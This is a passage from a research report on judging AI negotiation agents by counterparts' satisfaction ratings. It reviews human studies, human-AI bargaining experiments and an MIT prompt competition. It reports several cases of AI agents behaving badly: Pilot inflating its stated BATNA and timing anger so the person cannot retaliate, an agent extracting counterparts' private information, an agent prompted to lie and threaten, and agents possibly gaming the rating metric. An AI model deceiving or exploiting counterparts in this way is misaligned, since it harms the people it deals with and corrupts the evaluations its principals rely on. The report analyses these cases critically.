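In two-round negotiations, higher subjective value went with better later results when people met the same counterpart again, and with worse results when they met a new one. If a good mood were enough to improve performance, it should have helped in both cases. The benefit therefore more likely comes from something between the two people, such as trust or a willingness to share information. That would strengthen the case for scoring agents by their counterparts' ratings, since the agent's side may well share in the benefit. It also suggests that the rapport questions should predict later dealings better than the questions about the self, which measure something closer to pride. But this explanation rests on a comparison between separate studies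 that may differ in other ways, so it is still a hypothesis.

### Popular partners with ordinary results

Counterparts' ratings are an imperfect measure of bargaining skill, because negotiators with higher ratings don't always get better terms or create more value. Across five studies with 2,401 participants, Townsend and colleagues found that people preferred women as negotiating partners, although women's economic results were no different from men's.

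The most detailed ratings come from the business-school course, where 231 students negotiated face to face up to ten times with randomly assigned partners. They rated women 0.12 to 0.22 points higher than men on 7-point scales for building trust, fairness, listening and four other qualities. Women's results did not differ significantly from men's, and students did equally well against partners of either gender.

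Women also received higher ratings for trying to create value and "expand the pie", but their deals were no more likely to be integrative. The rating covered only effort, and sorting deals into just three categories (no agreement, non-integrative and integrative) could have hidden small differences in value created. Still, an evaluator who used this rating in place of the points would have credited women with an advantage that didn't show up in their deals.

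The ratings seem to have reflected something in how women wrote and bargained, not simply prejudice in their favour. In the anonymous campsite chats, people liked women more even though a separate group of readers couldn't identify a negotiator's gender from the text. When those readers guessed, they were right 52% of the time. Townsend and colleagues then showed chats to 773 people, some of whom saw a randomly assigned label saying that the partner was a man or a woman. Among people who saw a label, those reading a woman's messages liked her more by 0.32 points on a 7-point scale, whatever the label said. The label changed ratings by only 0.07 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

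Part of the explanation may be that women accepted offers more often. The researchers used an AI model to classify each turn in the campsite chats, and accepting offers accounted for about a fifth of the gap in liking (0.023 of 0.11 points). It was the only behaviour that still helped to explain the gap after they controlled for points and the participant's gender. The analysis was exploratory and left most of the gap unexplained.

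Accepting offers didn't noticeably hurt the women's results, since their average differed from the men's by about 0.02 points out of a possible 36. It would be risky to conclude that an AI agent can safely accept more offers, because these people were choosing which offers to accept. An agent that accepted indiscriminately might be just as popular and do much worse, and an evaluator who looked only at the ratings couldn't distinguish it from a selective one.

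Whether the women were more skilled depends on what counts as skill. Most people think a good negotiator is someone who gets good terms, and the women were no better at that. But they were better at making people want to negotiate with them again without giving up anything measurable, which is valuable if those people do come back.

None of the five studies followed participants to see whether they worked with the same partner again. Townsend and colleagues instead estimated the long-term benefit with a simulation based on the 94.4% of students who would work with a female partner again and the 91.9% who would work with a male one. In the simulation, everyone starts with one negotiation and gets another each time the partner agrees, until the first refusal. If the probability that the partner agrees is *p*, the expected number of negotiations is 1/(1 − *p*), or about 17.9 for women and 12.3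 for men. They therefore estimate that women would have about 45% more opportunities to negotiate. At $10,000 per negotiation, they estimate the difference at $54,950.

The gap is so large because both probabilities are close to 1. A rise from 50% to 52.5% would add only about 5% to the expected number of negotiations. The simulation also assumes that people always act on their wish to negotiate again and that someone whose partner refuses never finds another, whereas in practice a consultant who loses one client looks for a new one.

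The reported 95% interval for the advantage, 39% to 50%, is too narrow as well. It covers the randomness of the simulation but not the statistical uncertainty in the two survey percentages. A rough calculation from that uncertainty gives a range of about 7% to 110%. The simulation illustrates well how much a small preference could matter in a long relationship, but it isn't evidence that anyone has benefited from the preference.

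### When later dealings depend on goodwill

The same formula shows when a principal should care about renewals. Suppose the retailer orders boxes every year and the supplier decides each year whether to continue. The lopsided deal, at $1.10 and one week, gives the retailer 50 points over its BATNA each year. The trade, at $1.20 and one week, gives it 30. If the supplier renews with probability *p*, the retailer's expected total over the relationship is its yearly points divided by (1 − *p*).

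With a 90% chance of renewal after the trade, the retailer can expect ten deals and 300 points. The retailer would need six lopsided deals to match that, which requires a renewal rate of about 83%. So hard bargaining benefits the retailer only if it lowers the renewal rate by less than about 7 percentage points. When there is no chance of another deal, the lopsided one is better for the retailer, by 50 points to 30.

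The retailer may not need a survey to estimate the renewal rate, because it can often guess that the supplier gains much less from the lopsided deal (here 10 points over its BATNA, compared with 40 for the trade) and so has less reason to renew. A rating is worth collecting if it predicts renewals better than the terms alone. In the two-round study, subjective value predicted the wish to negotiate again and economic results didn't, which is encouraging. But a supplier that is losing money on a contract has a much stronger reason to leave than a study participant who did badly in one round.

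Goodwill can also matter within a single deal if someone still has to do the work afterwards. Hart and Schweitzer give the example of a homeowner who haggles with a landscaper and leaves him less motivated to do a good job. In later work they called this the economic relevance of relational outcomes, or ERRO. George Mason University's *How Negotiators Should Decide Whether to Play Nice or Rough* (2022) explains ERRO as how much the state of the relationship changes the counterpart's behaviour after the negotiation, and so the negotiator's own final economic result. In one of their experiments, participants played a boss negotiating salary with a new sales employee. The terms matter more when ERRO is low, but when it is high, a negotiator who damages the relationship to win better terms can end up worse off.

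An evaluator could therefore judge how useful a counterpart's ratings would be before collecting them, by asking how the counterpart can still affect the principal after signing. The landscaper can cut corners in ways that are hard to spot. A supplier of standard boxes has less opportunity to do so if the retailer can count and check the boxes and refuse to pay for bad ones.

How well a rating predicts later dealings also depends on who gives it. The landscaper who haggled will also dig the garden, but at a large supplier, the sales manager who rated the agent may have no influence over the factory, and a director who never spoke to the agent may decide whether to renew. The sales manager's rating would then be a poor forecast of what the company does, even if it accurately reflects how he feels.

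A negotiation can also affect how people who took no part in it behave, through the negotiator's reputation. Townsend and colleagues cite earlier research in which negotiators with good reputations got better economic results. A company that uses the same agent with thousands of suppliers could acquire a reputation quickly, since suppliers who compare notes are all describing the same negotiator. One supplier's bad experience could then make others more guarded, even if that supplier never deals with the company again. It is harder to test whether satisfaction ratings predict these effects, because researchers would need to follow people who heard about the negotiation as well as those who took part.

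In a one-off cash sale between strangers, the buyer normally has none of these reasons to care about the seller's rating. But if the two met through a website where sellers review buyers, the seller's opinion could affect whether the next seller agrees to deal with that buyer.

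## How human counterparts rate AI negotiators

People who negotiate with an AI agent tend to rate it higher when it concedes easily and reaches a deal quickly. Their ratings are only loosely related to the points they earn, and they often think well of agents that do badly for the side they represent. Most of the detailed evidence predates current language models. The agents in those studies sent structured offers or wrote messages of about six words, so the results show how people react to offers and refusals, but very little about how they react to charm.

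### A competition to be liked and to win

Most research on negotiation software has agents negotiate with each other, but the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition also has a human-agent league, in which they negotiate with people. Entrants build their agents on a platform called IAGO (Interactive Arbitration Guide Online). Each agent has separate rules for making offers, sending messages and showing emotions.

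In *Pilot*, Chawla and Lucas (2020) describe the agent that won the league in 2020. They designed it to score well and leave a good impression on its human counterpart, with whom it negotiated three times in a row. These goals conflict less in an integrative negotiation, where the agent can concede items worth more to the counterpart than to itself.

Pilot starts by asking people what they want, because earlier contests had shown that people usually answer truthfully and make few offers themselves. It then makes a high opening offer and concedes the items worth least to it, one by one, with friendly phrases such as "Let me help you out". It also asks for a favour once it has enough information about the person's preferences to profit from one, and returns the favour in a later negotiation by conceding three extra items.

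Two other features of Pilot have less to do with creating value. If a person asks about Pilot's BATNA, it gives a figure 1.5 times the true one. Someone who believes this figure may accept worse terms and still rate the agent as pleasant and honest. Pilot also shows only moderate emotions in the first two negotiations, but in the third it expresses anger when the person rejects an offer. The third negotiation is the last, so the person has no later one in which to retaliate.

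Chawla and Lucas report that Pilot created the most value while keeping a positive image, but they don't give the scores. Their paper is more useful for showing how designers tried to avoid a trade-off between likeability and success than for measuring its size.

### Selfish and fair agents

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured both points and ratings for six agents. The two sides had to divide books, hats and balls, which they valued differently. Each side could earn up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they didn't agree.

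The researchers first trained a model to imitate people in recorded negotiations. They then improved copies of it by reinforcement learning, in which an agent negotiates thousands of times with a simulated partner and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The reward is usually the agent's own points, which teaches it to be stubborn because the simulated partner accepts almost anything. The partner imitates the recorded negotiations, nearly 80% of which ended in agreement, and in one example it accepted a deal that gave it zero points.

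The researchers tried two remedies. The first changed the reward. If the agent gets *x* points and its partner gets *y*, the selfish reward is *x* and the fair reward is *x* − 0.75 × |*x* − *y*|. An 8–2 split is worth 8 to the selfish agent but 3.5 to the fair one, which would prefer a 6–6 split. The second remedy replaced the imitator as training partner with an agent that had already learned to be selfish or fair.

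They recruited people online and collected 583 conversations, about 100 for each agent. Each person took part only once.

| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Agent's points when there was a deal | No deal | Messages per conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair | Imitator | 5.72 | 5.99 | 6.32 | 5% | 4.4 |
| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6.43 | 6% | 4.7 |
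| Fair | Selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 6.12 | 5% | 4.9 |
| Selfish | Imitator | 4.70 | 5.58 | 6.96 | 20% | 8.7 |
| Selfish | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 6.88 | 24% | 6.5 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 6.54 | 10% | 6.3 |

The agents' own points did not differ significantly in statistical tests when impasses counted as zero. The selfish agents got more from each deal but failed to reach a deal more often. The exception was the selfish agent trained with another selfish agent. Its training partner didn't give in, so it had to learn to compromise, and people earned more points with it than with the other selfish agents.

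Afterwards, participants answered the same two questions as in the campsite study, rating on a 5-point scale how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent. They were significantly more satisfied with the fair agents and liked them more. Among the selfish agents, the one trained with a selfish partner got the best ratings, close to those of the fair agents.

Chawla and colleagues attribute the higher satisfaction to the extra points that people earned with fair agents, 5.73 on average compared with 5.16. The extra points can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of reward affected people's feelings much more than their points. The test statistics they report imply that the choice of reward accounts for about 8% of the variation in satisfaction and 9% of the variation in liking, but less than 1% of the variation in people's points.

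Impasses probably explain some of the difference. About 18% of negotiations with selfish agents ended without a deal, compared with 5% for fair agents, and someone who leaves with nothing may be much unhappier than someone who gets a poor deal. The haggling itself may explain more. In one sample conversation, a fair agent immediately accepted a person's proposed split, which was worth 8 points to the person and 4 to the agent. In another, a selfish agent rejected an even split and demanded the balls, which were worth nothing to it. The person gave up, and both scored zero.

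The study can't separate these explanations, because each agent's reward affected its offers, its refusals and the length of the conversation all at once. An evaluator could test them by comparing the ratings of people who got the same number of points from different agents.

### What people mean by an effective negotiator

In an earlier study with the same books, hats and balls, *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2021), participants also judged how skilled the agents were. The researchers wanted to train an agent that was neither too compliant nor too aggressive. During training, the agent's simulated partner flagged the moves it found least familiar, and an expert model demonstrated how to respond. The partner learned from these demonstrations to resist unfair demands, so the agent had to find better ones.

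In the study, 101 people each negotiated with this agent, the expert model and three comparison agents. One comparison agent was trained only to imitate people, one used reinforcement learning to maximise its own points, and one alternated between the two kinds of training. The negotiators exchanged structured moves, such as a proposed split or an agreement, so no agent could win anyone over by being polite.

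Examples from the human study show how differently the agents could behave with the same items and values:

| Agent | Agent's points | Person's points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 | 4 |
| Targeted data acquisition | 8 | 6 |
| Alternating training | 0 | 10 |

In the last case, the person asked for every item and the agent agreed. In the other two, the agent kept a hat that was worth nothing to it and 2 points to the person, so neither deal was on the Pareto frontier.

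After each negotiation, participants rated on 5-point scales whether the agent was effective, a pushover, an expert negotiator, fair to them, and fair to both sides. They also rated how likely they would be to let it represent them in a similar negotiation. They rated the targeted agent and the one with alternating training as the fairest and most effective, and were most willing to let these two represent them. The agent with alternating training also got the highest rating as an expert, although the pure reinforcement-learning agent had scored higher than it on the study's measure of self-interest, the agent's points minus the person's.

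Kwon and colleagues call this a discrepancy between which negotiators people see as effective and which ones gain an advantage. Participants also rated the targeted agent the least novel, although it had the highest computed novelty score. Their ratings were also inconsistent with each other. They thought the targeted agent was effective and would let it represent them, but they didn't consider it an expert and rated it the biggest pushover.

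Some of the disagreement may come from the objective measure, which subtracts the person's points from the agent's. An impasse gives both sides zero points, so it scores 0. Every agent had a negative average, so replacing a typical deal with an impasse would have improved its score. For example, an agent that accepts 6 points while the person gets 8 scores −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get for driving the person away. Participants who thought an effective negotiator should reach deals had a sensible view that this measure doesn't capture.

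Participants may also have answered less consistently because they were rushed. The whole session took only six to ten minutes, including instructions, a quiz, a practice round and a ten-question survey after each negotiation.

A counterpart's opinion of an agent's skill is a poor guide for a principal choosing an agent. A supplier, for example, knows whether the agent was reasonable and whether they reached a deal, but not how much more the agent could have got.

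### Language models that bargain like people

Language models can write messages that pass for a person's, so researchers have started asking counterparts how human an agent seems. *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies* (2024) compared a GPT-3.5 bot designed to reach fair prices with a bot built on the stronger GPT-4. Thirty people recruited in person each bargained as the buyer with both bots. They rated the fairness-driven bot higher for negotiation quality and about the same for human-likeness. So a stronger model doesn't necessarily get better ratings, although thirty people are too few for a precise comparison.

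Chaudhuri and De Bruyn (2025) found in *Bots Bargaining with Humans* that superficial human touches could make a bot seem human without improving people's evaluations of it. They also tested an efficient bot, which was so rational that people could easily exploit it, and a "superhuman" one, which got better economic results and seemed more human than actual people did. They warn that even bots that behave indistinguishably from people may cause an "uncanny valley" effect, in which something almost human makes people uneasy. This could lower ratings however well the bot performs.

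Chaudhuri and De Bruyn urge companies to measure more than objective outcomes, because subjective evaluations predict later negotiations and poor evaluations could harm customer relationships. That risk is plausible, but the two-round study of human negotiators linked subjective value to better later results only for the person who reported it.

Tests of newer models have measured points more than ratings. In the PieArena benchmark, trained business students negotiated with GPT-5 over the price of a property in 89 sessions and over a job offer in 55. They reached a deal in 92.1% of the property sessions and 92.7% of the job sessions, and GPT-5 matched or outperformed them. Zhu and colleagues also compare the reputations of different models, but these scores come from a judge, not from the students who bargained with GPT-5. A student who lost to GPT-5 might have admired its skill or resented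 it, and the deal would not show which.

### Knowing that the counterpart is a machine

People may expect less from an AI negotiator before they negotiate with it. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reviews a study by Sondern and colleagues (2025) that asked people to imagine negotiating a job with an AI system or a person. Participants expected to trust the AI less and to have lower subjective value afterwards, and giving it an avatar didn't remove the difference. People who actually negotiate with an AI might rate it differently.

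Erlei and colleagues (2022), also covered in the review, found that many people who had to accept or reject offers preferred a human opponent to an AI even when that choice cost them money. This complicates using willingness to negotiate again as a score, because a supplier might refuse another negotiation simply because it dislikes dealing with software. Making the agent more polite wouldn't necessarily help.

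Fu and colleagues then tested how people treat an AI counterpart in practice. They recruited 78 people in Osaka and had them divide 100 points in each of ten rounds. One side made an offer, and if the other side rejected it, the rejecting side made the next one, up to a maximum of three offers. Points lost value with delay. In the second stage, the first proposer's points were worth 60% of their original value and the other side's 40%. A third of the participants played against each other, and the rest played against GPT-5.4, which they knew was an AI model.

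The people who faced GPT-5.4 were divided into two groups. One group was told that the AI's points wouldn't count towards anyone's payment. In the other group, participants had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against somebody else, so an AI agent's points could benefit a person.

| Counterpart | Average opening offer by people | Even splits offered | Unfair opening offers accepted by people |
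| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 of 130 | 85.3% |
| AI whose points benefit nobody | 38.2 | 9 of 130 | 86.0% |
| AI whose points may benefit a person | 38.3 | 11 of 130 | 97.6% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered another person and were much less likely to propose an even split. But they accepted unfair offers (less than 50 points) about equally often from both. So an agent that people know to be an AI may get slightly worse offers, even if people are no more likely to reject the offers it makes.

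The rejections cost people money. GPT-5.4 nearly always offered 40 points, and someone who rejected that could get at most 40 in the next stage, and only by keeping everything. In the group where the AI's points benefited nobody, all 18 people who rejected an opening offer did so at this kind of cost. People were willing to lose points over an unfair split even when nobody gained from it. The same resentment could lower a satisfaction rating, but Fu and colleagues' results concern offers and acceptances, so they don't show whether it did.

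Vaccaro and Curhan report mixed evidence on whether people respond to AI negotiators as they do to human ones. Among the experiments they review, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than those from a person, and Shen and Jin (2024) found that consumers changed their counteroffers less when haggling with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed.

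An evaluator could separate the effect of an agent's behaviour from the effect of knowing it is an AI by showing people the same messages with different labels. Townsend and colleagues did this with gender and found that the messages mattered more than the label. But suppliers will usually know they are dealing with software, so ratings from people who think the agent is human could overstate how well it will be received.

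### Who benefits from the agent's gains

The largest effect in the Osaka experiment came from making it possible for the AI's points to benefit a person. Acceptance of unfair opening offers rose from 86.0% to 97.6%, and people reached agreements earlier. Their own opening offers didn't rise significantly on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that people became more willing to accept because a rejection could now hurt another person.

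This explanation depends on what participants understood. To avoid prompting them to be generous, the researchers didn't explicitly say that an AI agent's points could go to another participant. They said only that a participant's payment had some chance of depending on the AI agent's earnings. Someone who took this to mean the agent they were facing would have had a selfish reason to accept a bad offer, because they might be paid the agent's share. This misunderstanding would also explain the earlier agreements.

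The numbers are also small. The 26 people in one group rejected 18 unfair opening offers, and the 26 in the other rejected 3. Each person faced about five such offers, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the difference. The finding needs a replication in which participants know exactly who gets the AI's points.

An agent used in business always has a principal that benefits from its gains, so experiments in which the AI's points benefit nobody are a poor model of a supplier negotiation. Experiments in which the points go to another student in the laboratory are also a poor model if the principal is a large retailer. A supplier that knows its concessions benefit Walmart might be less generous than one dealing with a struggling local shop, even if the agent sends the same messages. The supplier's rating of the agent could partly reflect its opinion of the company.

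### People who leave before the survey

Counterparts who walk away are probably among the least satisfied, so leaving them out can make an agent look better than it is. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, the selfish agent that had trained with the imitator scored 6.96 points when there was a deal, the best of the six, but 5.58 with impasses included, the second worst. The same thing can happen to ratings. Suppose an agent reaches deals with 80 of 100 suppliers, who rate it 4 on average, while the 20 who leave would rate it 2. A gentler agent reaches deals with 95, who rate it 3.9 on average, while the 5 who leave would rate it 2. The gentler agent averages 3.8 over all suppliers and the first agent 3.6, but a survey of only those who signed would rank the gentler agent lower.

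The researchers in the fairness-driven bot study excluded conversations in which a participant ended the negotiation rather than agree to a price that would have benefited them. This removes people who weren't taking the task seriously, but it may also remove people who were too annoyed to continue.

Biased ratings are harder to avoid outside the laboratory. Walmart uses AI chatbots to negotiate with suppliers, and the fashion retailer ASOS uses one to haggle with customers over prices. A company that surveys its own suppliers or customers about such a system may hear mainly from those who finished the negotiation, while those who never agreed to talk to a chatbot may not get the survey. Suppliers who depend on the company for future orders also have a reason to be polite if the company can identify their answers. To interpret a reported satisfaction rate, readers need to know who collected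 it, how many people the company invited to negotiate, and how many answered the survey.

### Real and simulated counterparts

Researchers can use software as the counterpart instead of recruiting people, but the software may not react as people do. Chawla and colleagues' standard selfish agent seemed to do well against a model that imitated people, because the model rarely walked away. Real people walked away in a fifth of their negotiations with the agent.

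Simulated counterparts can also give misleading results about an agent's manner. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compared simulations, scored by a language model, with a study of real users. In one set of scenarios, AI-LieDar, making the AI more transparent lowered its warmth score in the simulations but raised users' warmth ratings. Transparency also worsened the simulated results for truthfulness and financial benefit, while the results with users were almost completely reversed. The simulations and the user study agreed more closely in a related scenario about emotions.

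The simulations replaced both the people in the conversations and the people rating them, so the reversal could have arisen because the conversations went differently, even if language models judge warmth well. To test the judging alone, researchers would need a language model to rate the same conversations that the users rated.

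## When language models rate each other: the MIT competition

AI agents rated each other with the SVI about 360,000 times in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran at MIT in February 2025. Agents with warm (friendly and empathetic) instructions got higher ratings than agents with cold ones. But the ratings depended almost entirely on whether the two agents reached a deal. Among agents that did, warmth made hardly any difference.

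### How the agents competed

The 278 contestants came from more than 40 countries, and about three in ten had considerable or extensive experience of negotiating. Each contestant wrote a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, telling an AI agent how to negotiate. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences in their results should come from the prompts. To make the results depend more on the prompts, the researchers first told the model to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation.

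In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. Contestants then saw their results and revised their prompts. The final round had 197 agents and three scenarios: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In every scenario, each agent met each of the others twice, once in each role. The two rounds included 180,098 negotiations, and each negotiation produced two ratings.

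Contestants knew that the counterpart's rating was one of the four criteria. The table below shows the deal rates and the ratings. Each agent's average rating comes from hundreds of counterparts, and the standard deviation measures how much these averages varied.

| Scenario | Deals | Average rating | Lowest-rated agent | Highest-rated agent | Standard deviation between agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
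| Used table | 75% | 5.10 | 2.52 | 5.62 | 0.38 |
| Used chair | 68% | 4.96 | 4.15 | 5.34 | 0.21 |
| Employment | 69% | 4.62 | 3.79 | 5.15 | 0.23 |
| Rental | 63% | 4.40 | 3.47 | 5.24 | 0.36 |

The deal rates are low. In the chair scenario, the buyer could get a similar chair from a store for $120 and the seller could sell to the store for $40, so any price in between was better for both. Almost a third of these negotiations still ended without a deal, and each failure lost the two sides a combined $80 in possible gains.

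### What warmth and dominance changed

The researchers had a larger model, GPT-4.5, read each prompt and score it from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. The scores are separate, so an agent can be high or low on both. An agent called Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, while The Art of the Deal scored 0 and 100. Therapist 2.0 was high on both. Loser, whose entire prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", scored 0 on both. One of the researchers also scored a fifth of the prompts and agreed well with GPT-4.5 (intraclass correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

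The warm prompts changed how agents wrote. An agent with 50 more points of warmth expressed thanks about 0.15 more times per message and asked about 0.2 more questions.

The next table shows how 50 more points of warmth changed an agent's results, holding dominance constant. The figures come from Vaccaro and colleagues' regressions.

| Scenario | Agent's own value, all negotiations | Agent's own value, deals only | Counterpart's rating, all negotiations | Counterpart's rating, deals only |
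| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used table | +$6 | −$6 | about +0.5 | +0.02 |
| Used chair | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) | about +0.25 | +0.01 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | about +0.5 | +0.005 (not significant) |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | about +0.5 | +0.015 |

The figures of 0.5 are rough because the researchers round the underlying coefficients to 0.01 per point of warmth. The true effect of 50 points could be from 0.25 to 0.75.

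Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, despite getting slightly worse terms. In the rental scenario, 50 more points of warmth multiplied the odds of a deal by about 1.6, which would raise the deal rate from 63% to roughly 74%. An average rental deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side, compared with 500 for an impasse, so the extra deals more than made up for the 90 points lost in each deal. Warmth also raised value created in both contract scenarios, but the effect disappeared when only completed deals were counted.

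Dominance mattered less. Across all negotiations, it slightly lowered the counterpart's rating in the used-table scenario and had no significant effect on ratings in the other three. Among completed deals, agents that scored 50 points higher on dominance gained about $4 more on the chair and 28 more points in the employment contract, with no significant gain on the table or the rental.

After the preliminary round, the average prompt became less warm and more dominant among the 157 contestants who could be compared across both rounds, even though warmth had improved results. The researchers suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change.

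### Deal or no deal

The effect of warmth on ratings almost disappears among completed deals, mainly because these ratings hardly vary. The average rating after a deal was about 5.7 in the two price scenarios and 5.6 in the two contract scenarios. The standard deviation was only 0.11 for the table and at most 0.26 in any scenario. Changing one answer by one point moves the overall SVI score by a sixteenth of a point, or about 0.06. So two counterparts who had both agreed on a price for the table typically gave nearly identical answers to all 16 questions.

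Their deals varied considerably. In the chair scenario, where agents had $80 to divide, the value they claimed in a deal had a standard deviation of about $29. A counterpart that gained $10 must usually have given almost the same rating as one that gained $60.

The average rating after an impasse can be estimated from the deal rate, the average rating after a deal and the overall average. For the chair, 0.68 × 5.7 + 0.32 × *x* = 4.96, where *x* is the average after an impasse, so *x* is about 3.4. A deal therefore raised the rating by about 2.3 points. The chair agents' deal rates had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, so differences in deal rate alone would give their average ratings a standard deviation of about 0.21.

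| Scenario | Rating after a deal | Estimated rating after an impasse | Spread expected from deal rates alone | Actual spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used table | 5.7 | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Used chair | 5.7 | 3.4 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Employment | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Rental | 5.6 | 2.2 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Counterpart subjective value closely matched the deal rate in all four scenarios. It was meant to be a separate criterion, but in this competition it mostly measured the same thing as the deal rate. The deal rate also affects value claimed and value created, so agents that reached many deals were rewarded for them on all three criteria.

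Ratings after completed deals vary so little here that there is almost nothing for warmth to explain, so comparing only those deals can't hide much of an effect. In general, it could hide a real one, because a warm agent may close difficult negotiations that a cold agent would have lost, and if counterparts are less happy with those deals, their ratings would lower the warm agent's average.

The pattern also suggests that these ratings would be less useful with better negotiators. Business students and GPT-5 nearly always reached a deal in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. If most agents reached nearly every available deal and newer models still rated every deal about 5.7, the agents would receive almost the same ratings. Newer models may well distinguish more between deals, but someone would have to test this.

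### Manner or price

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that counterparts routinely walked away rather than tolerate the tactics of The Art of the Deal, an agent prompted to lie, threaten and use personal attacks. Its many impasses also reduced the value it claimed.

In the example that Vaccaro and colleagues print, price is a simpler explanation than rudeness for why the agent The Art of the Deal failed to sell its chair. It called the buyer's offer laughable and demanded $140, and the buyer left to get a chair from the store for $120. A polite seller who insisted on $140 should have lost that buyer too. Loser also failed to sell the chair in its printed example because it wouldn't go below $200, although its messages were fairly courteous. Mr. Nice Guy opened at $100 and accepted $80, which is halfway between the two sides' alternatives.

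Warm and cold prompts can lead to different offers as well as a different tone. Contestants wrote their own prompts, and someone who writes a careful prompt about empathy may also have thought more about when to concede. The regressions control for dominance but not for the quality of the prompt or the size of the agent's demands. To isolate the effect of tone, researchers would have to have two agents make the same offers in different words.

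Curhan's explanation, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, is that warmth made deals more likely by keeping counterparts engaged. He adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may stay even if the other behaves badly. A supplier with one large customer might be in that position, unlike the chair buyer, who had a good alternative.

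The link between warmth and ratings is partly circular because of how the researchers measured warmth. Their instructions to GPT-4.5 gave three examples of warm prompts, one of which was advice on "how to enhance counterpart subjective value". A prompt that told the agent to get a high SVI rating would therefore count as warm. Contestants had reason to write such prompts because they knew that making a positive impression was a criterion.

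Some of the correlation may reflect agents that tried to score well on the measure rather than agents that were kind. The researcher's agreement with GPT-4.5 doesn't address this problem if both used the same definition. Rescoring the prompts without that example would be an easy check. The finding still isn't true by definition, because GPT-4.5 scored the prompts and not the ratings, and an agent can try to please its counterpart and fail.

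### How much a rank rests on

The 197 agents on the leaderboard have similar average ratings, so their ranking is less precise than it looks. Each chair agent had 392 ratings, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.14, so the standard error of an agent's average is 1.14/√392, or about 0.06. Two agents' averages would need to differ by about 0.16 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

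If the averages follow a bell curve, an agent in the middle of the chair ranking can't be reliably distinguished from the 50 or so agents directly above it or the 50 or so directly below. The same calculation gives similar numbers for the rental scenario and slightly larger ones for employment. It slightly overstates the uncertainty because all the agents faced the same opponents. Pooling the three scenarios would also reduce the uncertainty, but an agent that finished 80th could still easily have finished 110th.

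The top of the ranking is more secure. Before the final round, the researchers simulated competitions of different sizes and found that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough for the same agent to win at least 95% of the time. They later tracked the top three agents on each measure and report that their ranks were stable after about 200 negotiations. This is good evidence about the winners, whose scores are well separated from most others, but not about agents in the middle.

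A statistically significant difference may also be unimportant. The highest-rated chair agent averaged 5.34, 0.38 above the mean. If a deal adds 2.3 points to a rating, the agent would need a deal rate of 85%, about 17 percentage points above the 68% average, to get this score. The best deal rate in that scenario was 86%. A company choosing between agents would learn more from a deal rate of 85% than from a satisfaction score of 5.34.

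The overall winner, NegoMate, came first in points earned, second in counterpart subjective value and third in value created. Its prompt made it analyse both sides' priorities and plan its concessions before making an offer. Its results show that an agent can get both good terms and good ratings. But good preparation may have improved its ratings mainly by helping it reach deals.

### An agent that did well and rated badly

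One agent improperly extracted private information from its counterparts, which helped it come second in value claimed. However, it ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart subjective value, and this kept it from winning the overall competition. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that opposing agents found these negotiations deeply unsatisfactory, and they compare the result with research on how exploitation damages relationships between people.

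If that is right, the rating exposed misconduct that the agent's profits would have hidden, as a principal would hope. But the agent's prompt also told it to accept an offer only after the counterpart had repeated it five times. That probably lost it deals, and impasses alone could have put it near the bottom. In the printed example, the agent sold the chair for $120, so the buyer did no better than it would have at the store. If that buyer rated the deal as generously as buyers in other chair deals did, its answers wouldn't have revealed the exploitation.

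The agent's average rating in completed deals would help settle the question. If it was well below 5.7, counterparts were reacting to more than the impasses. If it was close to 5.7, an agent that used the same trick but was less stubborn could have both claimed a lot of value and been rated highly.

### Who is answering

The other agents in the competition gave the ratings, and each had instructions written by its own contestant. The Art of the Deal, for example, was instructed to claim victory whatever happened, so its answer to whether it felt it had lost may not be reliable.

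There is some evidence that the rater's own instructions affected its ratings. In further regressions that included the warmth of both agents, a point of warmth in the rater's prompt raised the rating by about 0.001 among completed deals, while a point in its counterpart's prompt raised it by between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Both effects are tiny, but the rater's warmth had the larger effect in every scenario.

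This means the absolute ratings depend on who entered. The same agent would get different ratings from friendlier or harsher competitors, so its 5.1 can't be compared with another agent's 5.1 from a different competition. That dependence doesn't make the ranking unfair, because each agent faced the same raters.

An agent could also rate its rivals harshly on purpose, but it would gain little in a competition this large. If it gave a rival 1 instead of 5.7 in both their chair negotiations, the rival's average would fall by only about 0.02. In a contest between five agents, harsh ratings could decide the result.

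### Checking AI ratings against human ones

Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether AI ratings match human ones on 228 cases from a separate study, *Smooth-talking Bots* (Vaccaro, Alsobay and colleagues, 2025). In each case, a person had negotiated with another person or an AI and filled in the SVI. The researchers gave the transcript to an AI with no negotiating instructions, told it to take that person's role and perspective, and had it fill in the same questionnaire without seeing the person's answers.

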